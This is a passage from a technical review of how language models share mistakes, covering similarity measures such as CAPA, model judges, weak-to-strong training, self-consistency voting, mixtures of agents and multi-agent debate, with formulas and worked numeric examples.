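Agreement when both are wrong doesn't reflect how often two models fail on the same questions. The strong models in the first table would both miss only 1 question in 100 if their failures were unrelated, but they both miss 4. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure that counts this as well. They call it Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA. It takes the observed agreement between two models, subtracts the agreement that their accuracy alone predicts, and divides by the largest possible difference:

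$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

For a single question, let $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ be the probabilities that the two language models give to option $o$. If each model drew its answer independently from its own probabilities, their answers would match with probability $\sum_o p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$. The observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the average of this sum over all questions. Using probabilities avoids treating two models as completely disagreeing when one gives an option 49 per cent and the other gives it 51.

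To calculate the expected agreement, Goel and colleagues imagine two unrelated models that are just as accurate and spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. If $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the real models give to the right answer, and every question has $k$ options, then

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{k-1}$$

A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree as much as unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and 1 is the maximum. If we treat every answer in the first table as certain, the strong pair's expected agreement is 0.813 and its observed agreement is 0.85, which gives a CAPA of 0.20. The weak pair's expected agreement is 0.413 and its observed agreement is 0.55, which gives 0.23. The two pairs are about equally alike by this measure, although the strong models tend to miss the same questions and the weak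 models tend to give the same wrong answers.

Goel and colleagues calculated CAPA for 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard on two difficult sets of questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in the same group from other developers. More accurate models had higher CAPA, both overall and within individual subjects. Since CAPA accounts for accuracy, this supports the finding by Kim and colleagues that better models make more similar mistakes.

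### Models that grade other models

Developers often use one model to grade another's answers, and shared mistakes distort the grades. Kim and colleagues took the most accurate model from each company on HELM and used its answers as the answer key for all the other models. When the judge gets a question wrong, this method marks the same wrong answer as correct and the right answer as incorrect. A model that always gave the same answers would therefore give its own copy a perfect score. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, often most of all those from their own company, and underrated more accurate ones.

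In a more realistic test, Goel and colleagues asked nine models to judge, without an answer key, whether other models' written answers were correct. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 per cent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67 per cent of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, however, Llama got 51 per cent right and the smaller Qwen model 41 per cent.

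Across judges, the correlation between a model's CAPA with the judge and the score it received averaged 0.84. Part of this is legitimate, because accurate models resemble accurate judges and deserve higher scores. When the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but stayed statistically significant for every judge. Picking a judge from another company therefore doesn't guarantee a fair grade. These correlations don't show that similarity causes higher scores, and that would be hard to test directly because nobody has a reliable way to make a model less similar to its judge without also changing its ability.

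AI judges can also make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of AI judge, at scoring work against written criteria. The language models made nearly all the errors that one decision model made with high confidence, even when the researchers warned them about a likely cause.

### Learning from a weaker model

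Differences between models are also useful in training. Researchers can train a small model for a task, have it label examples, and train a larger model on those labels. The larger model often ends up more accurate than its teacher, an effect called weak-to-strong generalisation. Goel and colleagues tried this with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. On average, the teachers were 79.2 per cent accurate, and training on their labels raised the larger models' accuracy from 75.1 to 82.5 per cent.

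The students gained more on tasks where they were less similar to their teacher. The correlation between CAPA and the gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy between student and teacher. The researchers attribute this partly to knowledge that the teacher has and the student lacks. To test this, they took the questions that the teacher got right and the student got wrong even after training on correct labels. Students trained on the teacher's labels instead answered 42 per cent of these correctly. Some of those answers could be lucky guesses, but the result fits the idea that a student gains less from a teacher that makes the same mistakes.

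### Five answers to every question

A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so one answer per question can be misleading about what two models have in common. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) had 38 models answer each question in ten benchmarks five times. The benchmarks included GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

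Five answers from each of two models make 25 pairings of one model's answer with the other's. The researchers leave out the pairings in which both answers are right, then calculate the share of the rest in which both models give the same wrong answer. Suppose the right answer is A, one model answers B four times and A once, and the other answers B twice, C once and A twice. Two of the 25 pairings match A with A and are left out. Eight of the remaining 23 match B with B, so the rate is 8/23, or 35 per cent. In the researchers' four examples for GPQA-Diamond, the rate over the whole test ranges from 2 to 47 per cent, so a team's choice of which two models to combine matters a great deal.

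Some wrong options are so tempting that even unrelated models would choose them. Tieman and Markou therefore estimate how often a pair would give the same wrong answer by chance:

$$\text{expected rate} = \frac{p_i\,p_j}{p_i + p_j - p_i\,p_j}\;\bar h$$

Here $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the two models' error rates. If their errors are independent, the fraction is the probability that both are wrong given that at least one is. The term $\bar h$ is how often two of the other 36 models give the same answer when both get a question wrong, so it is large if the test has many tempting wrong options. The corrected score adjusts the observed rate in the same way as CAPA. If both models are wrong 30 per cent of the time and $\bar h$ is 0.5, the expected rate is 0.088, and an observed rate of 0.20 gives a corrected score of 0.12.

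To predict which models fail together, Tieman and Markou compared how the models write. They collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and measured how different they were with a file compressor. A compressor shortens a text by exploiting repeated patterns, so two texts with similar patterns take up less space together than apart. If $C(x)$ is the compressed length of text $x$, the distance between texts $x$ and $y$ is

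$$\frac{C(xy) - \min\{C(x), C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x), C(y)\}}$$

Two texts that each compress to 100 bytes and together to 110 have a distance of 0.1. If they compress to 190 bytes together, the distance is 0.9. The researchers also compressed scrambled versions of the texts to remove the part of the distance that comes only from character frequency.

Models that wrote more differently by this measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten tests. After controlling for accuracy and differences in meaning, the rank correlation was −0.216 on average and −0.340 on GPQA-Diamond. The average corrected score fell from 0.167 for the pairs that wrote most alike to 0.086 for the pairs that wrote least alike. It barely changed with differences in meaning, averaging 0.141 for the closest pairs and 0.139 for the most distant. The correlation is modest, and the researchers have not yet tested whether teams of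 models chosen for writing differently perform better.

### Asking one model again

The variety within a team of copies depends on how much one model's answers vary when it answers the same question again. On the open-ended prompts, Tieman and Markou measured the distance in meaning between responses, where 0 means no difference. Responses from the same model were 0.197 apart on average, with averages for individual models ranging from 0.134 to 0.273. For pairs of different models, the distance ranged from 0.159 to 0.388. A second answer from the same model therefore usually adds less variety than an answer from a different model, although responses from the most varied models are further apart than responses from the most similar pairs of models.

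In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) made the same comparison for mistakes. They gave 15 open-weight models 529 questions whose answers can only be estimated, and measured each error in powers of ten, so an estimate of 1,000 when the answer is 10 has an error of 2. The errors of two answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.906 when both came from the same model and 0.591 when they came from different models. On 500 questions from a school science competition, the correlations were 0.887 and 0.557. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than others. As with the models that picked up a preference for an animal, the biggest difference was between exact copies and different models.

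The researchers also subtracted each model's average error on a question from its individual answers, and the remainders were almost uncorrelated between copies. Copies therefore share their model's typical error on a question and vary independently around it. These models answered at a low temperature, which may have reduced the variation.

A model can also be very consistent when it is wrong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed tests in which GPT-4.1 (April 2025) answered each of a set of GPQA-Diamond questions 50 times. On average, 89 per cent of its answers to a question were the same. When at least 80 per cent of its answers to a question agreed, the common answer was wrong 48 per cent of the time. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, had GPT-4o answer nine questions 1,200 times each without the passages they were about. On three of them it chose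 the same wrong answer more than 99 per cent of the time, even though the order of the options changed.

### Why different models share mistakes

The simplest explanation for some shared mistakes is that the answer key is wrong. Bradley found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models gave the same supposedly wrong answer. In six of these, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. But these were seven questions out of more than 12,000. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that 5.5 per cent of their questions had a suspect answer, and removing those questions changed the models' average errors by only about 5 per cent.

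Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve, however. Suppose 3 per cent of the answers in a key are wrong. If a model gets 40 per cent of the questions wrong according to the key, those errors account for at most 7.5 per cent of its mistakes. If it gets only 6 per cent wrong, they could account for up to half. Some of the rise in shared mistakes among the most accurate models may therefore come from correct answers that were marked wrong.

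Difficult or misleading questions can also produce shared mistakes among models that have nothing else in common. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time, often because that option was attractive. Goel and colleagues checked whether difficulty could explain why better models make more similar mistakes, and found that similarity rose only slightly on harder questions. Tieman and Markou's corrected scores also stayed above zero after they allowed for tempting options. But their formula assumes that two models' failures are unrelated, so questions that are hard for every model could account for part of a positive score.

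Models may also make the same mistakes because they share guessing habits. Two models that both answer "C" when unsure can give the same wrong answer without sharing a false belief. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that preferences for particular letters were the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models, apart from differences in overall skill. But most of this pattern came from one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, so letter preferences probably matter little for larger models.

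Overlap in developers' training data is a plausible general explanation, but the evidence is indirect because these studies compare existing models instead of varying the training data. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) provides some support from forecasting, where a faulty answer key is less of a concern because later events show who was right. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The same events surprise people too, so surprise alone doesn't explain the difference. Goel and colleagues also found that using a quite different architecture, Mamba, may not be enough to make errors more varied, which suggests that the similarity comes from the data or the training rather than the architecture.

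Instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, probably adds to the effect. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more similar as accuracy rose, and that this trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models. Ding suggests that instruction tuning can make a model concentrate on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, which would also help explain why copies repeat their mistakes so consistently. But Ding did not test this explanation, and Goel and colleagues describe their analysis of the causes as preliminary.

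## Voting by copies of one model and by different models

How much a group gains from majority voting depends on how often its members are wrong at the same time. Suppose three voters choose between two options, and each is right 70 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.343 and exactly two with probability 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4 per cent of the time. With five such voters the figure is 83.7 per cent, and with fifteen it is 95 per cent. If the voters always give the same answer, the majority is right 70 per cent of the time however many vote. Voting can also lower accuracy. If three independent voters are each right 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right only 35.2 per cent of the time.

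### How many independent voters a group is worth

Most groups fall between unrelated and identical. Let each voter's error have variance $\sigma^2$, and let $r$ be the correlation between any two voters' errors. The sum of $n$ errors has a variance made up of $n$ terms of $\sigma^2$ and $n(n-1)$ covariances of $r\sigma^2$. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the average error:

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big[1+(n-1)r\big]$$

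The average of $m$ independent errors has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of voters:

$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

With $n = 15$ and $r = 0.5$, $m$ is 15/8, or about 1.9. Adding more voters barely helps, because $m$ cannot exceed $1/r$, which is 2 here. With the correlations that Fortuna and Bertalanič measured on estimation questions, fifteen answers from one model are equivalent to about 1.1 independent answers, and one answer from each of fifteen models is equivalent to about 1.6.

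In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and the label chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine were worth 2.18 independent voters. Groups of five were worth 1.96 on average. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were right on 90.9 per cent of those, whereas independent voters of the same accuracy would almost always have been right when unanimous. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a lower average correlation, 0.206, among ten open-weight judges, which were worth 3.51 independent voters.

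*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the formula describes averaging, and a majority vote may gain more or less than it suggests. Two groups of fifteen voters can have the same individual accuracy, 70 per cent, and the same correlation, about 0.5, but different majority accuracy. In the first group, everybody repeats a single voter's answer on half of the questions and decides independently on the rest, and the majority is right 82.5 per cent of the time. In the second, every voter has a 91 per cent chance of being right on seven questions in ten and a 21 per cent chance on the other three. The majority is right on nearly all of the seven and wrong on nearly all of the three, so it does no better than a single voter. Copies of one model are much more like the second group.

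### Asking one model many times

Copies can still gain by voting, because a model doesn't always give its most likely answer. The usual method, self-consistency, takes several answers from one model and keeps the most common one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites an early result in which PaLM, a Google model, improved from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent on school maths problems when it voted over 40 answers per problem.

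Suppose a model is right 80 per cent of the time on eight questions in ten, and 30 per cent of the time on the other two because a misconception usually leads it to one particular wrong answer. Its average accuracy is 70 per cent. A vote over three answers per question raises this to 76.0 per cent, five answers to 78.6 and fifteen to 80.7. With more answers, accuracy falls back towards 80 per cent, because the vote already gets nearly all the easier questions right and its few lucky successes on the other two disappear. Voting removes sampling noise but doesn't correct the misconception. As answers are added, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the right answer is the model's most common one. The right answer can be the most common even if it comes up only 30 per cent of the time, provided the wrong answers are scattered enough that none comes up as often.

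The gain levels off early in strong models. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on competition maths problems rose from 98 per cent with one answer to 99.2 with three and 99.6 with fifteen. Loo considers this a poor return on fifteen times the computing, but it removes four fifths of the mistakes, which might be worthwhile where mistakes have serious consequences. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained only 0.4 points over 20 answers on questions that require combining several documents, which is one question out of the 250 Loo used. On maths, Flash-Lite peaked at about ten answers and declined slightly after fifteen. Loo attributes the decline to noise from the extra answers, but a few questions on which the model is usually wrong would produce the same curve, as in the example above. Loo also had a second model choose the most consistent answer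 instead of counting votes, which may have added errors.

On hard questions, voting among one model's answers can raise average accuracy while making many questions less likely to be answered correctly. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 answers to each of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions from two small models. Voting raised accuracy from 34.2 to 36.9 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3 to 31.3 per cent for Llama-3-8B. But it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6 per cent of the questions for Qwen and 65.7 per cent for Llama, by as much as 47 points. The averages rose because the gains on the remaining questions were larger.

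How much a model's answers agreed with each other was a poor guide to which questions it usually gets wrong and could leave out of the vote. On the questions where Qwen's answers agreed most, the most common answer was right 52.5 per cent of the time. For Llama the figure was 28.6 per cent, barely better than guessing among four options. Bahuguna also tried voting only when the first eight answers disagreed, which matched the accuracy of the full vote with about two thirds of the answers.

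### Two diverse agents against sixteen identical ones

Different models should do better than copies to the extent that their misconceptions differ. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, tested this with three small open-weight models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) on seven sets of questions about maths, logic, science, medicine and common sense. They built teams of 2, 4, 8, 12 and 16 agents at four levels of diversity. At the lowest level, all agents ran the same model with the same prompt. At the second, they ran the same model with different personas, such as "expert mathematician" or "careful logician". At the third, they ran different models with the same prompt, and at the highest, both the models and the personas differed. Teams of the same size made the same number of model calls at every level.

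Each team either voted once or debated for four rounds, during which agents read one another's answers. The table shows the best average score at any team size and the smallest team that matched sixteen identical agents.

| Team | Voting, best score | Voting, agents needed | Debate, best score | Debate, agents needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one prompt | 65.5 | 16 | 65.5 | 16 |
| One model, different personas | 66.0 | 8 | 66.1 | 12 |
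| Different models, one prompt | 71.5 | 4 | 71.3 | 4 |
| Different models and personas | 76.9 | 2 | 77.4 | 2 |

Two agents with different models and different personas scored 67.7 by voting, while sixteen identical agents scored 65.3 with eight times as many calls. Different personas alone added about half a point to the best score, and different models alone added about six. Together they added more than eleven, so personas seem to help mainly when the models already differ.

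Personas changed the wording of the agents' reasoning more than they improved the answers. Yang and colleagues measured variety by turning each response into a vector and computing the similarities between the vectors. If $\lambda_j$ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities, scaled so that they sum to 1, the number of effective channels is

$$K^* = 2^{-\sum_j \lambda_j \log_2 \lambda_j}$$

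The number of channels is 1 when all the responses point the same way and $n$ when $n$ responses have nothing in common. Two responses with a similarity of 0.9 count as 1.22 channels. When teams voted on ARC, a set of school science questions, identical agents had 1.20 channels. Giving the agents personas raised this to 1.35 but improved accuracy by only 0.2 points, while using different models raised it to 1.25 and improved accuracy by 2.5 points. Variety among the correct responses predicted accuracy much better than variety among the wrong ones. This is roughly what we would expect if personas mostly led the model to phrase the same misconceptions in new ways.

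The claim about two agents needs some care. If two voters disagree and a coin settles it, the pair is right with probability

$$ab + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[a(1-b) + b(1-a)\big] = \frac{a+b}{2}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are their accuracies. This is the average of the two, however different their errors are. A voting pair can therefore beat its members' average only if something other than a coin breaks the ties. The pair's advantage over sixteen copies must come partly from that, from which models were in the pair, or from prompts that made each agent more accurate on its own. Prompts can do this to a surprising degree. In a further test on formal logic, two copies of GPT-5 mini scored 0 per cent with the standard prompt and 35.7 with different personas. Since guessing gets about 25 per cent on these four-option questions, the standard prompt had probably led the model to answer in a form that the scoring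 program couldn't read.

The scores for one-model teams are also averages over the three models, whereas a user choosing one model would pick the best. The logic questions allow a comparison with the best one-model team. Without personas, the mixed team tied with it at two agents and beat it by 4 to 6 points at the larger sizes. With personas, the mixed team won by 3 to 4 points at three of the five sizes and lost by 0.8 and 1.6 points at the other two. The test has 126 questions, so the margins with personas are only one to five questions. Mixing still looks slightly better on balance, but the advantage is far smaller than the comparison of two agents with sixteen suggests.

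Mixing models helped more in debates than in votes, though partly because copies of one model debated badly. On the logic questions, eight mixed agents with personas scored 53.2 per cent after debating, 14.3 points above the best one-model team that debated. But eight copies of Llama with personas scored 52.4 per cent by voting, with a quarter of the calls. Averaged over the seven sets of questions, sixteen mixed agents also scored lower by debating than by voting, with 70.8 against 73.7 per cent without personas and 76.2 against 78.3 with them.

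### When the best model does better alone

A dispute about combining written answers also stems from the choice of comparison. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) proposed having several models each draft a response and another model, the aggregator, combine the drafts. It reported that drafts from different models consistently gave better results than the same number of drafts from one model.

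Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, repeated the 2024 comparison but took the repeated drafts from the best model available. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests how well models follow instructions, WizardLM-2 scored 53.1 alone and the other five models scored between 25.4 and 43.9. With the same aggregator, combining one draft from each of the six models gave 59.1, and combining six drafts from WizardLM-2 gave 65.7. Li and colleagues suspect that the 2024 comparison came out differently because it used a weaker model for the repeated drafts.

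Li and colleagues then varied the quality and variety of the drafts in more than 200 experiments. Scores rose with both, but more with quality. On a set of maths problems, an increase of one standard deviation in the drafts' average quality was associated with a gain of 4.7 points, and the same increase in variety with a gain of 2.8. On knowledge questions, the gains were 2.6 and 1.8 points. These are correlations across the mixtures they tried, but another test by the same group gave a similar result. After combining 30 drafts from Qwen2-7B on the knowledge questions, they added drafts from a second model. Adding drafts from Llama-3.1-8B, which was about as accurate as Qwen, raised the score by about 2 points, while adding drafts from a coding model that was 5 points less accurate lowered it by more than 1.5.

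Combining drafts from two models doesn't always beat combining drafts from one, even when the models are similar in quality. In a comparison on the same questions, with six drafts each, three drafts from Qwen and three from Llama scored 70.7, while six from Qwen scored 69.0 and six from Llama scored 71.3. On their own, the two models scored within a quarter of a point of each other.

Voting can also do worse than the best single model when the voters differ in accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, fifteen models voted on 305 four-option questions, and the majority was right on 84.3 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. The vote did beat eleven of the fifteen models, and the average model scored only about 75 per cent. But with one vote each, the weaker models could outvote the few that knew the answer.

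At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, and the paper concludes that the group knows the answers but no rule without access to the correct ones can recover them. That figure is weak evidence of knowledge, because fifteen random guesses among four options would include the right answer 98.7 per cent of the time. A better aim for a voting rule would be to beat 90.5 per cent. The paper didn't test weighted votes or a vote among the four strongest models, which all scored above 85 per cent.

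### Similar quality, or a rule that knows whom to trust

A little arithmetic shows how good the weaker members have to be. Let one voter be right with probability $a$ and two others with probability $b$, with unrelated errors and two options. The majority of the three beats the strongest voter alone when

$$\frac{b}{1-b} > \sqrt{\frac{a}{1-a}}$$

If the strongest of three voters is right 90 per cent of the time, the other two must each be right more than 75 per cent of the time for a majority vote to beat the strongest voter alone. With two partners at 80 per cent, the majority is right 92.8 per cent of the time, and with two at 60 per cent, 79.2 per cent. In the second case, a rule that took the voters' accuracies into account would always follow the strongest voter, since two weak votes against it are weaker evidence than its own.

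The members also need to make different mistakes. Kohli's nine judges had error rates between 28 and 36 per cent, so if their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. It was actually right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single judge 71.8. On two other sets of sentences, the majority scored 77.7 and 88.7 per cent, and the best judge 84.2 and 91.2. Choosing the best judge after seeing the scores raises its score a little, but not by enough to explain the 6.5-point gap on the first of these two sets.

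Differences in the models and baselines help explain why the results for mixtures differ. Yang and colleagues mixed three models of roughly similar ability and compared them with their average, which favours mixing. Li and colleagues and the Colombian benchmark compared mixtures of unequal models with the best model in each mixture, which favours the single model. A mixed team should win when its members are about equally good and err on different questions. Otherwise it needs a rule that picks the right member. The earlier finding that the most accurate models make the most similar mistakes suggests that it is hard to find models among the best that err on different questions.

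Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, work out how good such a rule has to be. Let $M$ be the average quality of a mixed team's answers, $O$ the average quality of its best answer to each question, and $\mu$ the quality of the best single model. A rule that picks at random has skill 0, and one that always finds the best answer has skill 1. If the quality of the chosen answer rises evenly between $M$ and $O$, the mixed team beats copies of the best model once the rule's skill exceeds

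$$s^* = \frac{\mu - M}{O - M}$$

If the best model scores 70, the mixed team averages 60 and its best answers average 85, the rule needs a skill of 0.4 for the team to match copies of the best model. This calculation assumes that copies give equally good answers, so the rule gains nothing by choosing among them. Given the gains from repeated sampling, this assumption is too strong, and it makes the threshold too low.

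One experiment compared a team of different models with a team of copies of one model on 42 open-ended tasks, measuring how often each team's final answer beat that of a single copy of Claude Opus. The mixed team won 81 per cent of the time when AI judges picked its best answer, 50 per cent with a majority vote, and 18 per cent when a model merged the answers. The team of copies won 51 per cent of the time with judges. The judging may have been partly circular, since the same kind of AI judgement chose the answers and scored them. When judges that had taken no part in the selection scored the answers, the ranking stayed much the same but the win rates shrank by more than half.

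When the question has a definite answer, weighted votes can provide some of the same benefit. *Best-of-∞* (2025) combined GPT-OSS-20B and Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 on a 2025 maths competition, weighting each model's votes by its contribution. With unlimited answers per problem, GPT-OSS-20B scored 90.0 per cent alone, Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 scored 73.0, and the two together scored 93.3. The competition has 30 problems, so adding the weaker model gained about one problem.

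Kohli found that weighting votes helped much less when the voters shared their mistakes. Weighting the nine judges by accuracy, even with the correct labels, closed at most 11 per cent of the accuracy gap between the actual majority and a majority of independent judges. Following the best judge would have worked better, but that was Qwen3-32B on one set of sentences and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another, and identifying it would have required labelled examples from each task.

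## Debate within one model and between models

Agents in a debate see one another's answers, unlike agents that only vote. One agent with a good argument can therefore persuade the rest, but a wrong majority can also sway the one agent that was right. Yilun Du and colleagues introduced multi-agent debate for language models in 2023. Each agent first answers the question alone, then reads the other agents' answers and reasoning and keeps or revises its own. The agents may repeat this step for several rounds, and a majority vote over their last answers decides the result.

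Suppose three agents must work out the price of a £50 jacket after a 20 per cent rise and then a 20 per cent cut. In the first round, A and B answer £50 because they think the two changes cancel out, and C answers £48. A vote now would give £50. In the second round, A and B might follow C's calculation, from £50 to £60 and then to £48, and correct their answers. But C might instead switch to £50 because the other two agree, and then all three would be wrong.

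Du and colleagues reported that copies of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better by debating than a single agent did on arithmetic, factual questions and short biographies. Those gains are now mostly of historical interest because a debate uses far more computing than a single answer. Three agents debating for three rounds write nine answers, so later researchers asked how well nine answers would do without the debate.

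### Nine answers, with and without debate

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) made this comparison using 23 open models with 0.6 to 109 billion weights. Three copies of each model debated for three rounds. Each model also answered every question nine times separately, and a majority vote decided the final answer. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

| Task | One answer | Debate | Vote over nine answers |
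|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| School maths problems | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| Academic multiple choice | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Commonsense multiple choice | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

Debate beat a single answer by 3 to 7 points wherever there was room to improve. It matched the vote on three tasks and scored 2.3 points lower on the fourth. It also used 3.4 times as many tokens, because agents reread one another's reasoning in every round.

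In an early version of this comparison, debate scored 1.8 points below the vote. Ferreira and colleagues traced almost all of that gap to long transcripts, which left some agents no room to write an answer. The scoring program marked those empty answers wrong. When agents had more room, the gap shrank to 0.06 points. Other poor results for debate may have the same cause if nobody checked for empty answers.

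Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *M3MAD-Bench*, found that same-model debate beat a vote over five answers for four of five models, by 0.5 to 1.3 points averaged over seven sets of text questions. But each debate produced at least six answers, so it used slightly more computing than the vote even before counting the rereading.

Some of the gain from debate comes from asking agents the same question again. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, separated this from the effect of other agents' arguments. Teams of ten copies of a model answered and then revised twice, under one of three conditions. In a debate, each agent saw the answers and reasoning of the other nine. Agents revising alone saw only their own previous answer. In the last condition, agents saw reasoning about unrelated problems. A vote decided the team's answer each time. The questions were school maths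 problems with awkwardly large numbers and multiple-choice questions from subjects such as college physics and formal logic.

| Model and task | One answer | Debate | Revising alone | Unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 25.6 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 19.7 | 39.3 | 41.0 | 40.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B, maths | 24.7 | 20.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 57.3 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 65.0 |
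| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 46.0 | 45.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B, multiple choice | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |

Debate scored below revising alone in all six rows, although the differences for Llama were small enough to be due to chance. Qwen solved more maths problems after reading reasoning about unrelated problems than after reading its copies' attempts at the same problem. The copies may have picked up useful arithmetic steps from the unrelated reasoning, but the result still gives little support for having copies read one another's work.

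Models that reason at length before answering may debate better. Ten copies of a reasoning version of Qwen3-8B scored 86 per cent on the multiple-choice questions by voting straight away, 87 after revising alone and 90 after a debate. On the maths problems, debate lowered the score from 73 to 72. Each test had only 100 questions, so a few questions account for these differences.

### Why copies may gain nothing by talking

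There is also a theoretical reason to doubt the value of debate among copies. Choi and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under certain assumptions, an agent's expected belief in the right answer stays the same from one round to the next. This makes the belief a martingale, like a gambler's money in a fair game, which may go up or down but on average doesn't change. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restates the result and shows what would make it fail.

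In the model, an agent spreads a total weight $W$ over the possible answers and puts a share $p$ of it on the right one. It answers at random in proportion to these weights. The agent then reads $n$ answers and adds a weight $w$ to whichever option each one names. If the agents who wrote them believe in the right answer with probability $\bar p$ on average, the reader's expected new belief is

$$\frac{pW + w n \bar p}{W + w n}$$

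When $\bar p = p$, this equals $p$. The result therefore assumes that agents count their peers' answers without judging the arguments, and that the peers are on average as likely to be right as the agent reading their answers. The second assumption is natural for copies.

Suppose an agent has a total weight of 10, with 4 on the right answer, and reads three answers that each add 2. On average, 40 per cent of the added 6 goes to the right answer, which brings its weight to 6.4 out of 16, still 40 per cent.

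Agents can do better than this if they can tell good arguments from bad ones. Liu and colleagues add a term for the agent's own criticism of what it has read. If that criticism adds a weight of 4 and puts 60 per cent of it on the right answer, the agent reaches 8.8 out of 20, or 44 per cent. They therefore train a model on pairs of its own conflicting answers, rewarding it for reaching the right one, and report that this improves debates. They also prove that the guaranteed gain from good criticism grows only slowly with the number of rounds. Over those rounds the agents' answers become more alike, so the final vote corrects fewer mistakes.

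The same formula applies to a mixed team. Suppose three agents, each with a weight of 10, assign the right answer probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, and each reads the other two. The strong agent's probability falls to 0.71 and the weaker agents' probabilities rise to 0.54, so the average stays at 0.6. Mixing models spreads the strong agent's knowledge, but it raises the team's average belief only if agents that are right are harder to persuade than agents that are wrong, or if the arguments themselves also influence beliefs.

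### A right minority and a wrong majority

Whether a debate beats a vote among the same agents depends on what happens in cases like the jacket. Suppose there are two possible answers and each of three agents is right with probability $a$, independently of the others. Let $r$ be the probability that a lone right agent brings the team round, and $l$ the probability that a lone wrong agent does. Unanimous teams don't change their minds. The team then gains over a vote in $3a(1-a)^2 r$ of cases and loses in $3a^2(1-a)\,l$, so debate is better when

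$$\frac{r}{l} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

If agents are right 70 per cent of the time, a lone right agent must be at least 2.3 times as persuasive as a lone wrong one. If they are right 90 per cent of the time, it must be at least nine times as persuasive, because a lone dissenter is then usually wrong.

If $a = 0.7$, $r = 0.4$ and $l = 0.1$, the team is right about 82 per cent of the time after the debate, compared with 78 per cent for a vote among the three. If $l$ is 0.2, the debate's figure drops to 77 per cent, below the vote's accuracy. The debate also uses six answers, while a vote among five independent answers would be right 84 per cent of the time.

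In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments, agents often moved towards the majority answer. When Qwen agents debated multiple-choice questions, 90 per cent of an average team agreed by the last round, compared with 82 per cent when agents revised their answers alone, but the debating teams were right less often. The researchers report that up to 85.5 per cent of agents adopted their peers' most common answer, but this figure seems to include agents that already held that answer, which would overstate how often agents switched to it.

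Debate sometimes overturned a correct majority. In 100 of 300 attempts at the maths problems, Ministral succeeded when revising alone but failed when debating. In 56 of those, most of the debating agents had been right in the first round. Ministral agents with a right answer abandoned it 70 per cent of the time after reading their peers' answers. Agreement within the team also fell, so this looks more like confusion than conformity.

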